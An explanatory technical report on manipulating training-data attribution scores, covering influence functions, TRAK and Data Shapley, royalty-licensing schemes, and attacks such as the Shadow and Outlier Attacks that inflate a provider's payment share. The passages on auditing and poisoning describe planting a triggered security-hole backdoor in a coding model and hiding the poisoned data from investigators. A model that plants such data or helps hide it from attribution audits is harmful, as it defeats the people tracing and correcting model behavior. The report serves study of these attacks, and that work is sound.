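# Robustness of Training-Data Attribution Scores to Adversarial Manipulation

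## What attribution scores measure and who gains by changing them

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior. A model such as an image classifier or a chatbot has parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training algorithm adjusts step by step to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its training examples. An attribution method takes the trained model, the training examples and a chosen output, and gives each example a numerical attribution score for that output. If a music model produces a ballad, for example, the method ranks the training recordings by their estimated contribution to it.

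The usual definition of "had to do with it" is counterfactual. An example's removal effect is the change in the model's behavior if the developer trained it again without that example. A group of examples, such as all of one singer's recordings, also has a removal effect, which need not equal the sum of its members' effects. For instance, removing one of two identical copies of a song changes very little, but removing both may change a lot.

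The obvious alternative to this definition is similarity, which credits the song the output most resembles and is roughly the standard copyright law uses. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that royalties for AI-generated music should instead follow the removal effect, which it calls "causal attribution". On public and proprietary music data, the paper found that similarity identifies the few most influential recordings but agrees poorly with the removal effect overall. One plausible reason is that a model can learn something about chord changes from a recording without ever producing output that sounds like it.

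### Estimating the removal effect

Measuring removal effects directly would take one retraining per example, which is out of the question for a large model. The influence function is the classic shortcut. It is a first-order estimate, computed from the trained model alone, and Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^\star)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^\star)$$

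where $z$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test example or output in question, $L$ is the loss and $\theta^\star$ stands for the trained parameters.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, the training gradient, gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter increases. Training moves parameters against this gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The middle factor, the inverse of the Hessian $H$, converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. Where the loss curves steeply, the same gradient changes the parameters only slightly, because even a small change would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Where the loss is nearly flat, it changes them much more. The first factor, the test gradient, converts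 the parameter change into a change in the loss on the test example.

The product is the rate at which the test loss changes as $z$ gets more weight in training. Leaving $z$ out of a set of $n$ examples takes away a weight of $1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. Note the sign: an example that helps the model has *negative* influence, because more of it lowers the loss. Payment needs the opposite convention, with high scores for helpful examples. (The literature is loose about this. Yadav and colleagues keep the minus sign and still treat a higher score as more valuable.)

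A model consisting of a single number, fitted by least squares to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, illustrates the approximation. Training returns the mean, 4, and without the 10 it would return 2.5. The influence function predicts 2.8. The 10 is 6 above the mean and the curvature is 1, so the predicted drop is 6 divided by the five data points, or 1.2. The exact calculation divides by four instead of five, and the difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

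The derivation holds for a strictly convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss isn't strictly convex. The Hessian is also far too big, with $10^{18}$ entries for a billion parameters. The methods that come up most often in work on manipulation each get around these problems differently.

The gradient dot product drops the Hessian and multiplies the training gradient by the test gradient. The score is high when the two examples would move the parameters in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses it because it is among the methods that need the least compute. Its drawback is that it treats every direction in parameter space as equally easy to move in.

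TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters near their trained values. This reduces the problem to something like logistic regression, where influence estimates work well. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, then corrects for overlap among the compressed training gradients, as the inverse Hessian does above. Averaging over several separately trained models reduces noise.

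LoGra, from Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, is an influence-function method for language models. It also uses projected gradients, but it does the projection inside each layer of the network. A layer's gradient is built from two much smaller pieces, the signals coming into the layer and the errors coming back. LoGra projects those pieces, so it never forms the full gradient. Choe and colleagues noticed that unusual sequences with very large gradients can dominate the scores. The problem is especially bad for language because a sequence's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, the small chunks in which a language model reads and writes text.

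Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, comes from cooperative game theory and starts from a different question. Write $V(S)$ for the test performance of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the data $D$. The score of example $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \big]$$

which is the performance that $i$ adds, averaged over all subsets of the other data with every subset size counting equally. The removal effect on performance is just one term of this sum, the one in which $S$ contains everything else. The two can disagree sharply. Two identical copies of a useful song each have a removal effect near zero, yet Data Shapley gives both the same positive credit. The number of subsets doubles with each added example, so in practice one samples them.

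### From scores to payment

Converting attribution scores into payments requires a rule. Most of the work on manipulation uses a top-k rule, under which the $k$ highest-scoring training examples for each output receive a fixed amount each and the rest receive nothing. Wang and colleagues, who take the rule from the royalty proposal of Deng and colleagues, argue that it avoids paying for noise. Training is random, so a second run on the same data yields a somewhat different model, and the estimates for examples that contribute little are the least reliable.

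What a party earns under the rule is its compensation share, the fraction of all top-k places that its data fills. Let $A$ be the party's examples, $V$ the set of outputs and $\tau(z,v)$ the score of example $z$ for output $v$. Then

$$c(A) = \frac{1}{k\,|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_{z \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\, z \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest-scoring examples for } v \,\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 outputs and $k = 100$ there are 100,000 places, and a provider whose examples fill 5,000 of them gets 5% of the money.

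For generated text, the same count is taken over positions in the text. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on twenty books, had it continue 200 passages, and ranked the training examples at five positions in each continuation, with $k = 1000$. Before any manipulation, the fifteen books treated as the work of outside authors earned 72 cents of each dollar, close to the 75 cents expected if every book earned the same.

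Under the top-$k$ rule, first place and $k$-th place earn the same, so a provider who cheats only needs scores high enough to make the top $k$. The number of places is also fixed, so pushing a rival's examples out can be as profitable as pushing one's own in.

### Payment schemes in operation

In a payment scheme, a data provider wants high scores for its own data and low scores for everyone else's. If the pool of money is fixed and all of it goes to outsiders, the developer neither gains nor loses by how it is divided. But the developer keeps the payment for each top-k place that goes to data it can use for free, such as public-domain books or recordings it already owns. It then wants low scores for the data it pays for and high scores for the rest.

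These incentives have started to appear in real contracts, most visibly in music. Stim, the Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a license for AI companies in September 2025. Under Stim's *License for AI services*, a company must use a Stim-approved attribution provider that can determine which works influenced a generated piece and to what extent, and must pass the analyses on to Stim. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, names the startup Sureel as the preferred provider. Songwriters are to be paid both for training and for later use of the outputs. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the first licensee, the Stockholm startup Songfox, will use Sureel to trace its outputs back to human-made works. Stim launched the scheme as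 a test, with what it called "a deliberately limited repertoire".

Other organizations have announced plans that are at an earlier stage. The Canadian royalty society SOCAN (2026) recognized Musical AI as an approved attribution partner in July and said the two would explore how attribution could support payments to songwriters. Musical AI's platform tracks what percentage of a piece of generated audio comes from each licensed source, according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur, and the startup SoundBreak AI trains on music licensed through its partnerships. Also in July, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that independent artists and labels who distribute through Symphonic could opt in to a share of AI revenue, and that Sureel would track the use of their work.

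Some plans to share AI revenue don't depend on attribution. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Warner Music's artists and songwriters will share in what the music generator Suno earns from its more than two million paying subscribers. A label could divide that money without attribution, for example in proportion to streams, as Spotify does.

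Warner also agreed to buy Sureel on June 10, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel is to remain a standalone platform, and nothing suggests that anyone has manipulated its scores. But the deal would make a large owner of recordings the owner of the company that scores recordings, in a scheme whose license calls for neutral third-party attribution. Warner describes the technology as creating "AI DNA" for each work and tracing how models use the work's component parts. This description doesn't establish whether Sureel's scores estimate removal effects, so it is unclear how far findings about TRAK or LoGra apply to them.

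Researchers at Sony AI have published a method that attributes generated music by unlearning. They make the model "forget" an output and then check which training tracks this affected most. As Complete Music Update (2026) points out, the method yields a score for each track, not a percentage for each artist. Someone still has to decide how to convert track scores into payments to artists, and that rule can also be exploited.

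### Auditing and tracing harmful behavior

Auditors use attribution to check what a model learned from, for example in copyright disputes. Infringement in US law typically requires both similarity and access, and Deng and colleagues suggest that attribution could supply technical evidence of access by showing that a particular work influenced a particular output. The rights holder therefore wants a high score for its work, while the developer wants a low one.

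Influence scores can also help make a model fairer by identifying the training examples that make it treat one group of people worse than another, so that developers can drop or reweight them. Yadav and colleagues point out that a manipulator who wants the final model to stay unfair only needs to scramble the ranking, not give any particular example a high or low score, because developers will then drop or reweight the wrong examples.

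The third use is tracing a model's bad behavior back to its training data. Suppose a coding model inserts a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. An investigator can score the training data for that output, read the highest-scoring examples, remove those responsible and retrain. Whoever planted those examples wants them to score low, or wants enough innocent examples to score higher that the investigator never reaches them. An honest data provider may also prefer a low score, since a high one could bring blame or liability, and a developer might prefer a ranking that places outside data above its own.

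People have a reason to inflate attribution scores when the scores determine payments, and to lower them when investigators treat a high score as suspicious. A method that resists inflation does not necessarily resist attempts to lower scores.

### The possible manipulators

Studies of manipulation specify in advance what the manipulator wants, knows and is allowed to do. Security researchers call this a threat model. The table gives the usual version for four parties. In joint training (second row), several participants, such as hospitals, build one model without pooling their data. Each computes updates on its own examples and sends only those updates.

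| Manipulator | Aim | Knowledge | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | A larger compensation share | Either the kind of data in use and the training algorithm, or just the model's answers to queries; not the model's parameters, the exact training set or the scores | Small changes to real examples before handing them over |
| Participant in joint training | More credit than its data deserves | Its own data and the shared model in each round | Choosing its data; sending altered updates or false reports |
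| Developer | Lower payments to outsiders, or higher scores for chosen examples | The model and the training data; not always the attribution method | Any training choice that keeps the model about as useful |
| Planter of harmful data | A harmful behavior that investigators can't trace | Anything from a guess at the training data to an insider's full view | Adding or altering a limited number of examples |

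Researchers set the limits in the last column, and a real cheat may not keep to them. Wang and colleagues allow their data provider only small changes because large or unnatural ones would be easy to detect. Keating and colleagues forbid their developer to edit the authors' data, tamper with the scoring or hand over a decoy model, since such attacks would succeed trivially and prove little. Each finding applies only to the adversary it describes, and a stronger adversary may do better.

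Parties in different rows can also be the same or work together. In the setup of Yadav and colleagues, a single party trains the model and computes the scores, and may collude with some of the data's sellers. Keating and colleagues, by contrast, assume an independent attributor who holds authentic copies of the data and scores the exact model that produced the output. This second arrangement is much closer to what Stim's license calls for and is harder to cheat.

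The usual tests of attribution methods assume that none of these four parties is present. A typical test retrains a model on many random subsets of an ordinary dataset and checks how well the scores predict the resulting differences. Deng and colleagues ran a check of this general kind when they validated their music scores against retraining. The data in such a test comes from people with nothing to gain from the scores, and the developer trains the model only to make it accurate. In 2024, Wang and colleagues looked for earlier attacks on attribution and found only a brief trial, in the first version of the royalty proposal, of a few simple tricks such as submitting the same data more than once.

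## When a changed score counts as manipulation

If a provider changes its data and its attribution score rises, the method may be overestimating what the data contributes, or the model may really depend more on that provider than before. A better attribution method could correct an overestimate but could not reduce the model's dependence on the provider.

Let $r$ be the removal effect of the provider's data and $s$ its score, in the same units, when everyone behaves honestly. Let $r'$ and $s'$ be the same quantities after the manipulation. The method's error is $s-r$ before and $s'-r'$ after, so the change in the score splits exactly into two parts:

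$$s' - s \;=\; \underbrace{(r' - r)}_{\text{change in removal effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[(s' - r') - (s - r)\big]}_{\text{change in error}}$$

In influence gaming, the manipulator changes the removal effect itself, in a way the user of the score did not mean to reward, and the score follows. In score distortion, the manipulator shifts the method's error in its own favor. One manipulation can do both. (Data Shapley doesn't estimate the removal effect, so for that method $r$ has to be the exact Shapley value.)

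In rule gaming, the scores are correct and the party's data as a whole contributes no more than before, but the payment rises because of how the rule turns scores into money. The standard example is copying data to fill several top-k places. Another is misreporting costs, which can be done without changing the data. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that a seller can gain by reporting a false cost for their data, whether payments are based on removal effects or Shapley values.

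*Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), an early proposal for dividing profits among data providers, warned that paying people for data gives them a reason to make it up, or to submit copies altered slightly to avoid detection.

### An example with ten numbers

In a simple example, the model is the mean of ten numbers. Nine of them are 0 and the provider's number is $a$, so the mean is $0.1a$. Without the provider's number the mean would be 0, so the removal effect is $0.1a$. The influence function divides the number's distance from the mean, $0.9a$, by ten, which gives $0.09a$.

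As in the earlier example with five numbers, the estimate falls short because it divides by all ten instead of the nine that remain. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing each estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, which measures how much the example alone determines the model's fit at its own position. Here $h$ is 1/10, and $0.09a$ divided by 0.9 is exactly $0.1a$.

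If the provider raises $a$ from 1 to 5, the removal effect rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the score from 0.09 to 0.45, a fivefold increase in both. The score rises by 0.36 and the removal effect by 0.40, so the error changes by −0.04, slightly to the provider's disadvantage. The method is nearly accurate throughout, but if the provider's true number was 1, the provider has still multiplied its score by five, as it would have under a perfect method.

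In an example of score distortion, $a$ stays at 1, but the developer cheats by adding 0.3 to the true mean of 0.1 and giving the attributor a model of 0.4. The provider's number is now only 0.6 above the model, so its score falls by a third, from 0.09 to 0.06. But if the developer repeats its whole procedure without that number, including the added 0.3, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.4, so the provider's contribution, measured by the removal effect, is still 0.1.

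Nobody could hide such a shift in a model with one parameter. Yadav and colleagues worked with image classifiers of roughly 76,000 to 206,000 parameters, where there are far more ways to change the parameters while keeping accuracy about the same. Their attacks change only the trained model, without tampering with the data or the influence calculation.

### Retraining as a test

One can distinguish influence gaming from score distortion by retraining the model without the data to measure the removal effect. Influence gaming raises the removal effect along with the score, while score distortion raises only the score.

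When the manipulation replaces a provider's whole contribution, the change in removal effect is easier to compute. The model trained without that contribution is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the change is the difference between a model trained on the manipulated data and one trained on the honest data. Researchers who stage an attack have both versions of the data. An auditor usually has only the manipulated version, and can check whether the score matches the current removal effect, but not how either has changed.

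The measurement is noisy for neural networks because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey, reports that the number of models needed to estimate one example's removal effect grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the acceptable standard deviation. Halving the noise therefore takes about four times as many models.

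*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a relative of LoGra that needs fewer computing resources, includes a careful version of the measurement for unmanipulated data, using GPT-2 small, an early language model, and 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one chosen sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, except that the chosen sequence was missing from its batch. This pairing removes much of the noise, and averaging over seeds removes more.

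The rank correlation between scores and measured removal effects was only about 0.36 for LoGra and 0.40 for the new method. A gap between the score and the removal effect is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless it is shown to be larger than it would be for honest data.

Averages over seeds can also hide an effect. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful training examples. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the other raises it by 1% in one training run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who trains once will probably notice only the first example, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should care more about the second.

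For this reason, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) redefines influence as a change in the whole distribution of results over training runs. In a small regression task in the paper, the example that changed this distribution most had only a modest effect on the mean, but removing it made the results much more uncertain. A retraining test that compares only means would miss a manipulation with this kind of effect.

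Panda and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They train a model many times, leaving the data out in half the runs, and measure how reliably they can tell from the results whether it was included. The same design would work for comparing training on honest data with training on manipulated data.

### Ordinary instability and the worst case

Attribution scores also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) varied the random starting point, the data order and the batch size one at a time. Scores from different runs agreed poorly, and average correlations stayed below 0.15 for scores computed by actually leaving examples out. When Panda and colleagues swapped just two training images in the order, the influence score of one was high if it came early in training and much lower if it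 came later. The influence function has no term for any of these factors. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that it can't account for when an example appeared or which optimizer the developer used.

Scores also depend on how the Hessian is approximated. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compared three approximations on GPT-2-type models and found that the method affected how many of the top-scoring examples were relevant, and in what way. The paper also scales every gradient to the same length so that outliers don't dominate. In the ten-number example, this scaling would give the provider the same score for $a=1$ and $a=5$. That prevents the inflation, but only because the score no longer tracks the removal effect, which is five times larger for $a=5$.

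A manipulator can change a score much more than random changes of the same size would, so measuring how much scores vary under random changes does not show how far a manipulator can move them. Suppose an image has $d$ pixels, a provider can move each one up or down by $\varepsilon$, and each move raises or lowers the score by $g\varepsilon$. If the provider picks the directions at random, the moves mostly cancel, and the total effect averages zero with a typical size of $g\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the provider knows which direction raises the score at each pixel, the effect is $g\varepsilon d$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28.

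In real scores, the gap between random and targeted changes is less tidy but still present. Wang and colleagues tried random pixel changes on MNIST as a baseline, and the provider's compensation share went from 0.98% to 0.97%. Targeted changes of matching size raised it to between 4.8% and 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, random changes raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, and targeted changes raised it to about 2%.

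Averaging the scores over many training runs removes errors that differ from run to run, but it doesn't close this gap because it keeps whatever the runs have in common, including the effect of a deliberate change to the data. The provider can manipulate the scores even in the ten-number model, which has no randomness to average out.

A manipulator can also exploit ordinary instability in the scores. Shuffling the training data at random only adds noise, but a developer who tries a hundred orders and keeps the one that pays outsiders least is manipulating the scores. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study a related choice for Data Shapley and similar scores, which is how to define performance. They measure the worst case as the largest difference in outcome for a chosen set of data between any two equally defensible definitions.

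One example is a linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables. Data Shapley requires measuring the performance of models trained on small subsets, but ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. For those subsets, the analyst might switch to a regularized regression or count them as worthless. This choice doesn't affect the model in use, but it can change who gets credit. Both sets of scores are correct under their own definitions, so calling either one distorted makes sense only if the parties agreed on a definition beforehand.

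### Data poisoning

Ordinary data poisoning also involves tampering with training data, but the attacker's aim is to change the model's behavior, and any change in the attribution scores is a side effect. The attacker might want to make the model less accurate, for example, or plant a hidden trigger.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack in one setup. Ten participants jointly trained an image classifier, and the one with the lowest score acted as the attacker. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker mislabeled its images, a classic form of poisoning. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 64.7%, while the attacker's share of the credit rose only from 5.5% to 5.9%. An attack designed to raise the score increased that share to 16.8%, but accuracy ended at 77.6%, so monitoring accuracy alone would have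 revealed the poisoning but not the manipulation.

A single attacker can have both aims, as when someone plants a harmful behavior and also wants to keep investigators from tracing it.

### Three hard cases

A provider might notice that unusual material pays well and record songs in a language the model has hardly seen. This raises both the removal effect of its data and its score. The provider did this for the money, but a large part of the reason to pay by contribution is to get people to supply data the model lacks. In the ten-number example, this is equivalent to finding a real 5.

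In a clear case of influence gaming, a second provider edits a real 1 to look like a 5. The resulting model, removal effect and score are identical to the first provider's. No attribution method can use these results to tell the providers apart, because the only difference is how each obtained its 5.

Wang and colleagues' Outlier Attack makes small edits to real examples so that they become outliers for a model. This looks like influence gaming, but the main experiments report compensation shares, not removal effects, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from influence gaming and how much from distortion.

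An edit is hardest to classify when it also improves the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a cheating participant with images of only some classes used a generator to make synthetic images of the missing ones, tuned to push the shared model in the direction it was already moving. The participant's share of the credit rose in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Accuracy rose in three of them, by as much as 7.1 percentage points, and fell in the other six, by as much as 4.4. The participant's score also rose under a leave-one-out measure, which drops a participant and records the change in performance. The synthetic images therefore seem to have changed what the participant contributed rather than merely distorting its score, though Gao and colleagues still call this an attack.

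### Intent, usefulness or the removal effect

The best argument for judging manipulation by intent is that a payment scheme has to distinguish a provider who found a 5 from one who faked it, and it can't do so from the numbers alone. Faking is usually cheaper, so a scheme that pays equally for both will mostly get fakes. But the honest provider wanted the money too, so that motive doesn't distinguish them. Only the faker deceived the buyer, who would not have paid had it known where the 5 came from. Deception is also easier to establish than motive, since a contract can define genuine data and an inspector can ask for the original recording.

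Usefulness is most convincing as a standard when the buyer only wants a better model. Synthetic images that add seven points of accuracy are then worth paying for, whatever the supplier intended. But songwriters earn royalties for influencing an output, whether or not they improve it, and an investigator tracing a harmful behavior wants the least useful data to score highest. Usefulness also depends on how performance is measured, which brings back the problem Diehl and Wilson describe.

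A third party can, in principle, measure the removal effect without guessing at motives or deciding what makes a model good. Comparing it with the score also shows what needs fixing. If the score changed but the removal effect didn't, the attribution method is at fault and a better one might help. If both changed together, a more accurate method won't help, and the buyer has to verify the data or change what it pays for. The removal effect can't show wrongdoing, because it is the same for a real 5 and a fake one.

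The most workable approach is probably to use the terms on which a party supplied the data or trained the model to decide whether a change was manipulation, and the removal effect to decide which kind. Usefulness mainly affects how much harm was done. By this standard, the participant with the synthetic images was gaming its influence if the agreement called for its own real data, even in the runs where the model improved. If the agreement allowed synthetic data, the participant was simply supplying useful data in those runs.

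## Raising scores by altering contributed data

The easiest way for a provider to break such an agreement is probably to supply real data with edits too small for the buyer to notice. Wang and colleagues devised two ways to choose those edits, the Shadow Attack and the Outlier Attack. In their main experiments, the attacks multiplied the provider's share of compensation by 1.9 to 6.4.

### Two rounds of data

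Many developers buy data repeatedly to give language models recent facts, trading models recent prices, or music generators new music. A provider can therefore learn from one round how to cheat in the next. In the study's first round, honest providers supply all the data and the developer trains a model on it. In the second, the developer keeps that data, adds new data that includes the cheating provider's, trains a new model, and pays under the top-$k$ rule.

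The provider never sees the real training data, the outputs that determine payment, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. It also doesn't know which attribution method the developer uses. For the Shadow Attack, it knows how the developer trains models and can get similar data. For the Outlier Attack, it can only send inputs to the first-round model and read the predictions.

These conditions help the provider only if not much changes between rounds. In most of the image experiments, 10,000 of the 11,000 second-round examples came from the first round. In the text experiment, the attack still worked when a quarter of the second-round data was new.

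### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack borrows a technique from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker can't inspect the real model, so it trains imitations, called shadow models, and studies those instead.

Here the provider draws 50 datasets from its own supply of similar images, adds to each one the images it plans to sell, and trains a shadow model on each. It can then compute attribution scores on these models to estimate, before the sale, how much its images would earn.

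Next, the provider edits the images to increase its compensation share. It maximizes the total of the scores, which changes smoothly as the pixels change, instead of the share itself. The share is a count of top-$k$ places, and changing a pixel slightly usually leaves every rank the same, so there is no gradient to follow. Editing an image also changes the shadow models trained on it, but retraining 50 models after every edit would take far too long, so the provider keeps the original ones.

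The scores come from the cheap gradient dot product. For one training image $z$ and a set of test images $v$, the total score on a shadow model is

$$\sum_{v} \nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(v) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\Big(\sum_{v}\nabla_\theta L(v)\Big)$$

The sum in parentheses doesn't depend on $z$, so it stays fixed while the provider edits the image. The attack computes how the dot product changes with each pixel and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises it, in ten small steps. The edited image then has a training gradient that is longer, closer to the direction that would help on the test images as a group, or both.

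The developer in these experiments calculated payments with influence functions, TRAK or Data Shapley. Edits chosen with gradient dot products, which take less compute, raised those scores too. The shadow models don't need the same design as the developer's model. When the developer trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, edits chosen with ResNet-18 shadow models raised the provider's share from 0.95% to 2.13%, and edits chosen with smaller ResNet-9 shadow models raised it to 1.96%.

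### Why unusual data scores high

The Outlier Attack exploits a bias in many attribution methods, which tend to give high scores to data that the model finds surprising. TRAK's formula shows where the bias comes from. For a single trained model, and leaving aside the sign, the score is

$$\tau(z,v) = (1-p_z)\;\phi(z)^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(v)$$

where $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of $z$, $\phi$ is the compressed gradient of the model's output, and $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all the training examples. If the model is 99% sure of the correct label, the first factor is 0.01. If its confidence drops to 60%, the factor is 0.40, and the score is 40 times larger if nothing else changes. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly exerts almost no pull on the parameters.

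The inverse matrix adds to the effect because it is large in directions that few other training examples use, so an unusual example shares credit with fewer other examples. This raises its score only if the outputs depend on the same directions. An image whose unusual features are unrelated to any output gets a score near zero.

Statisticians were using influence to find outliers in regression data as early as 1977. This bias toward outliers is more of a problem when someone wants to know which data explains a given output. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured its severity by listing the five most helpful CIFAR-10 training images for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions filled the 50,000 places with only 4,869 different images, and the model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of just 0.51. Correcting each score for how much the image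 changes the model overall raised these figures to 26,430 images and 0.93.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LoGra, reports the same bias in language models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. It therefore uses one of the *RelatIF* corrections, which divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence. Doubling the length of a training gradient doubles both the score and this square root, so the corrected score stays the same. An attacker can still raise the corrected score by changing the gradient's direction, which the Shadow Attack also tries to do. Wang and colleagues didn't test their attacks against corrected scores.

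A high score for an outlier can be accurate. Barshan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST. They picked 100 test images and, for each, retrained the model without the training image that had the highest influence score. This changed the parameters about ten times as much as leaving out the image with the highest corrected score, so at least in this model, the outliers do have large effects.

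### The Outlier Attack

If surprising data scores high, a provider can profit by making its data more surprising. The Outlier Attack does this by keeping an image's correct label and altering the image until the first-round model assigns that label a lower probability. Labeling an image of a 3 as an 8 would also make it surprising, but the model would learn something false from it, so the image would probably get a negative score, and the developer may well spot the wrong label.

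The result is an adversarial example, an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a model to make errors. Attackers normally use adversarial examples against a finished model, but here the provider sells them as training data. The provider does not need to know the real training set, because an image that causes errors in a model trained on that data is probably unusual compared with it.

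To find the edits for logistic regression on MNIST, the provider shifts each pixel up and then down, querying the model each time to compare the losses. With 784 pixels, this takes 1,568 queries per image. The provider then moves every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the loss. For the neural networks, it goes through the pixels one at a time, tries adding or subtracting 0.1, and keeps any change that raises the loss. Both procedures need the model's probabilities, so they wouldn't work directly on a service that returns only a label.

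The text version of the attack is much less subtle, and anyone reading the altered passage would notice the changes. It targets NanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare to predict one character at a time. The provider masks characters in a passage to find the 15 that matter most for predicting the next 20, then replaces them with whichever characters raise the loss most. The model's context window is 64 characters, so the attack changes nearly a quarter of it.

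### What the theorem covers

The provider makes its image surprising to the first model, but the developer pays according to the second. By then the model has trained on the edited image and may no longer find it surprising. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this costs the provider little. Let $z'$ be the edited example, $\hat\theta$ the parameters of a model trained on $n$ examples with the original version, and $\hat\theta'$ the parameters after retraining with the edited one. Then the influence function satisfies

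$$\tau(z', v; \hat\theta') \;=\; \tau(z', v; \hat\theta) + O(1/n)$$

which means that the two scores differ by at most a constant divided by $n$. The same holds for the scores of the examples that nobody edited.

The earlier model of nine 0s and one provider's number is a small example of this. Before dividing by the number of examples, a number's score is its distance from the mean. Suppose the provider changes its number from 1 to 5. On the old model, with a mean of 0.1, the 5 scores 4.9. Retraining moves the mean toward the new number, to 0.5, so the score drops to 4.5 and the provider loses a little of the gain. With 999 zeros instead of nine, the two scores would be 4.999 and 4.995.

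The proof limits how far the parameters can move when one example changes. It assumes that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction, and that no single example's loss changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance. If the parameters move a distance $d$ from their old optimum, the average loss on the old data rises by at least $md^2/2$. Swapping one example can offset at most $2Ld/n$ of this rise, so $d$ can't exceed $4L/(mn)$. Over such a short distance, the gradients and the Hessian barely change, and therefore the scores barely change.

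The theorem shows that an edited image's score on the old model carries over to the new one, but not that the edit raised the score, so none of this proves that the attack works. Making an image more surprising tends to lengthen its training gradient, but a longer gradient can also make a negative score more negative.

The assumption about curvature also fails for neural networks, which account for four of the five experimental settings. Even logistic regression satisfies it only with an added penalty on large parameters. The error also grows in proportion to the number of examples changed. In most of the image experiments, the second round altered or added 1,000 examples, compared with 10,000 original ones, so the error bound is about a tenth of an unknown constant. Even a small error can change which examples rank in the top $k$ when scores are close together.

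### What the attacks earned

The evidence that the attacks work is therefore experimental. Each cell in the table gives the provider's compensation share with its original data, then with its edited data, with the ratio in brackets. The last column is a control in which the provider changed pixels at random by a matching amount.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random edits |
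|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% → 4.77% (4.9) | 0.98% → 6.31% (6.4) | 0.98% → 0.97% |
| Digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% (2.9) | 1.12% → 2.18% (1.9) | Not run |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% (4.2) | 1.12% → 6.68% (6.0) | 1.12% → 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% (2.2) | 0.95% → 1.76% (1.9) | 0.95% → 1.25% |
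| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | TRAK | Not run | 0.35% → 0.92% (2.6) | Not run |

Wang and colleagues print the ratios as percentages and describe the Outlier Attack's effect as "inflation ranging from 185% to as much as 643%". This is easy to misread. The figure of 643.9% for logistic regression means that the new share is 6.4 times the old one, an increase of 544%. The 185.2% for ResNet-18 is an increase of only 85%, so the share didn't even double. (Two of the paper's ratios for the Shadow Attack, 456.1% and 217.3%, don't match the shares printed beside them, which give 487% and 224%.)

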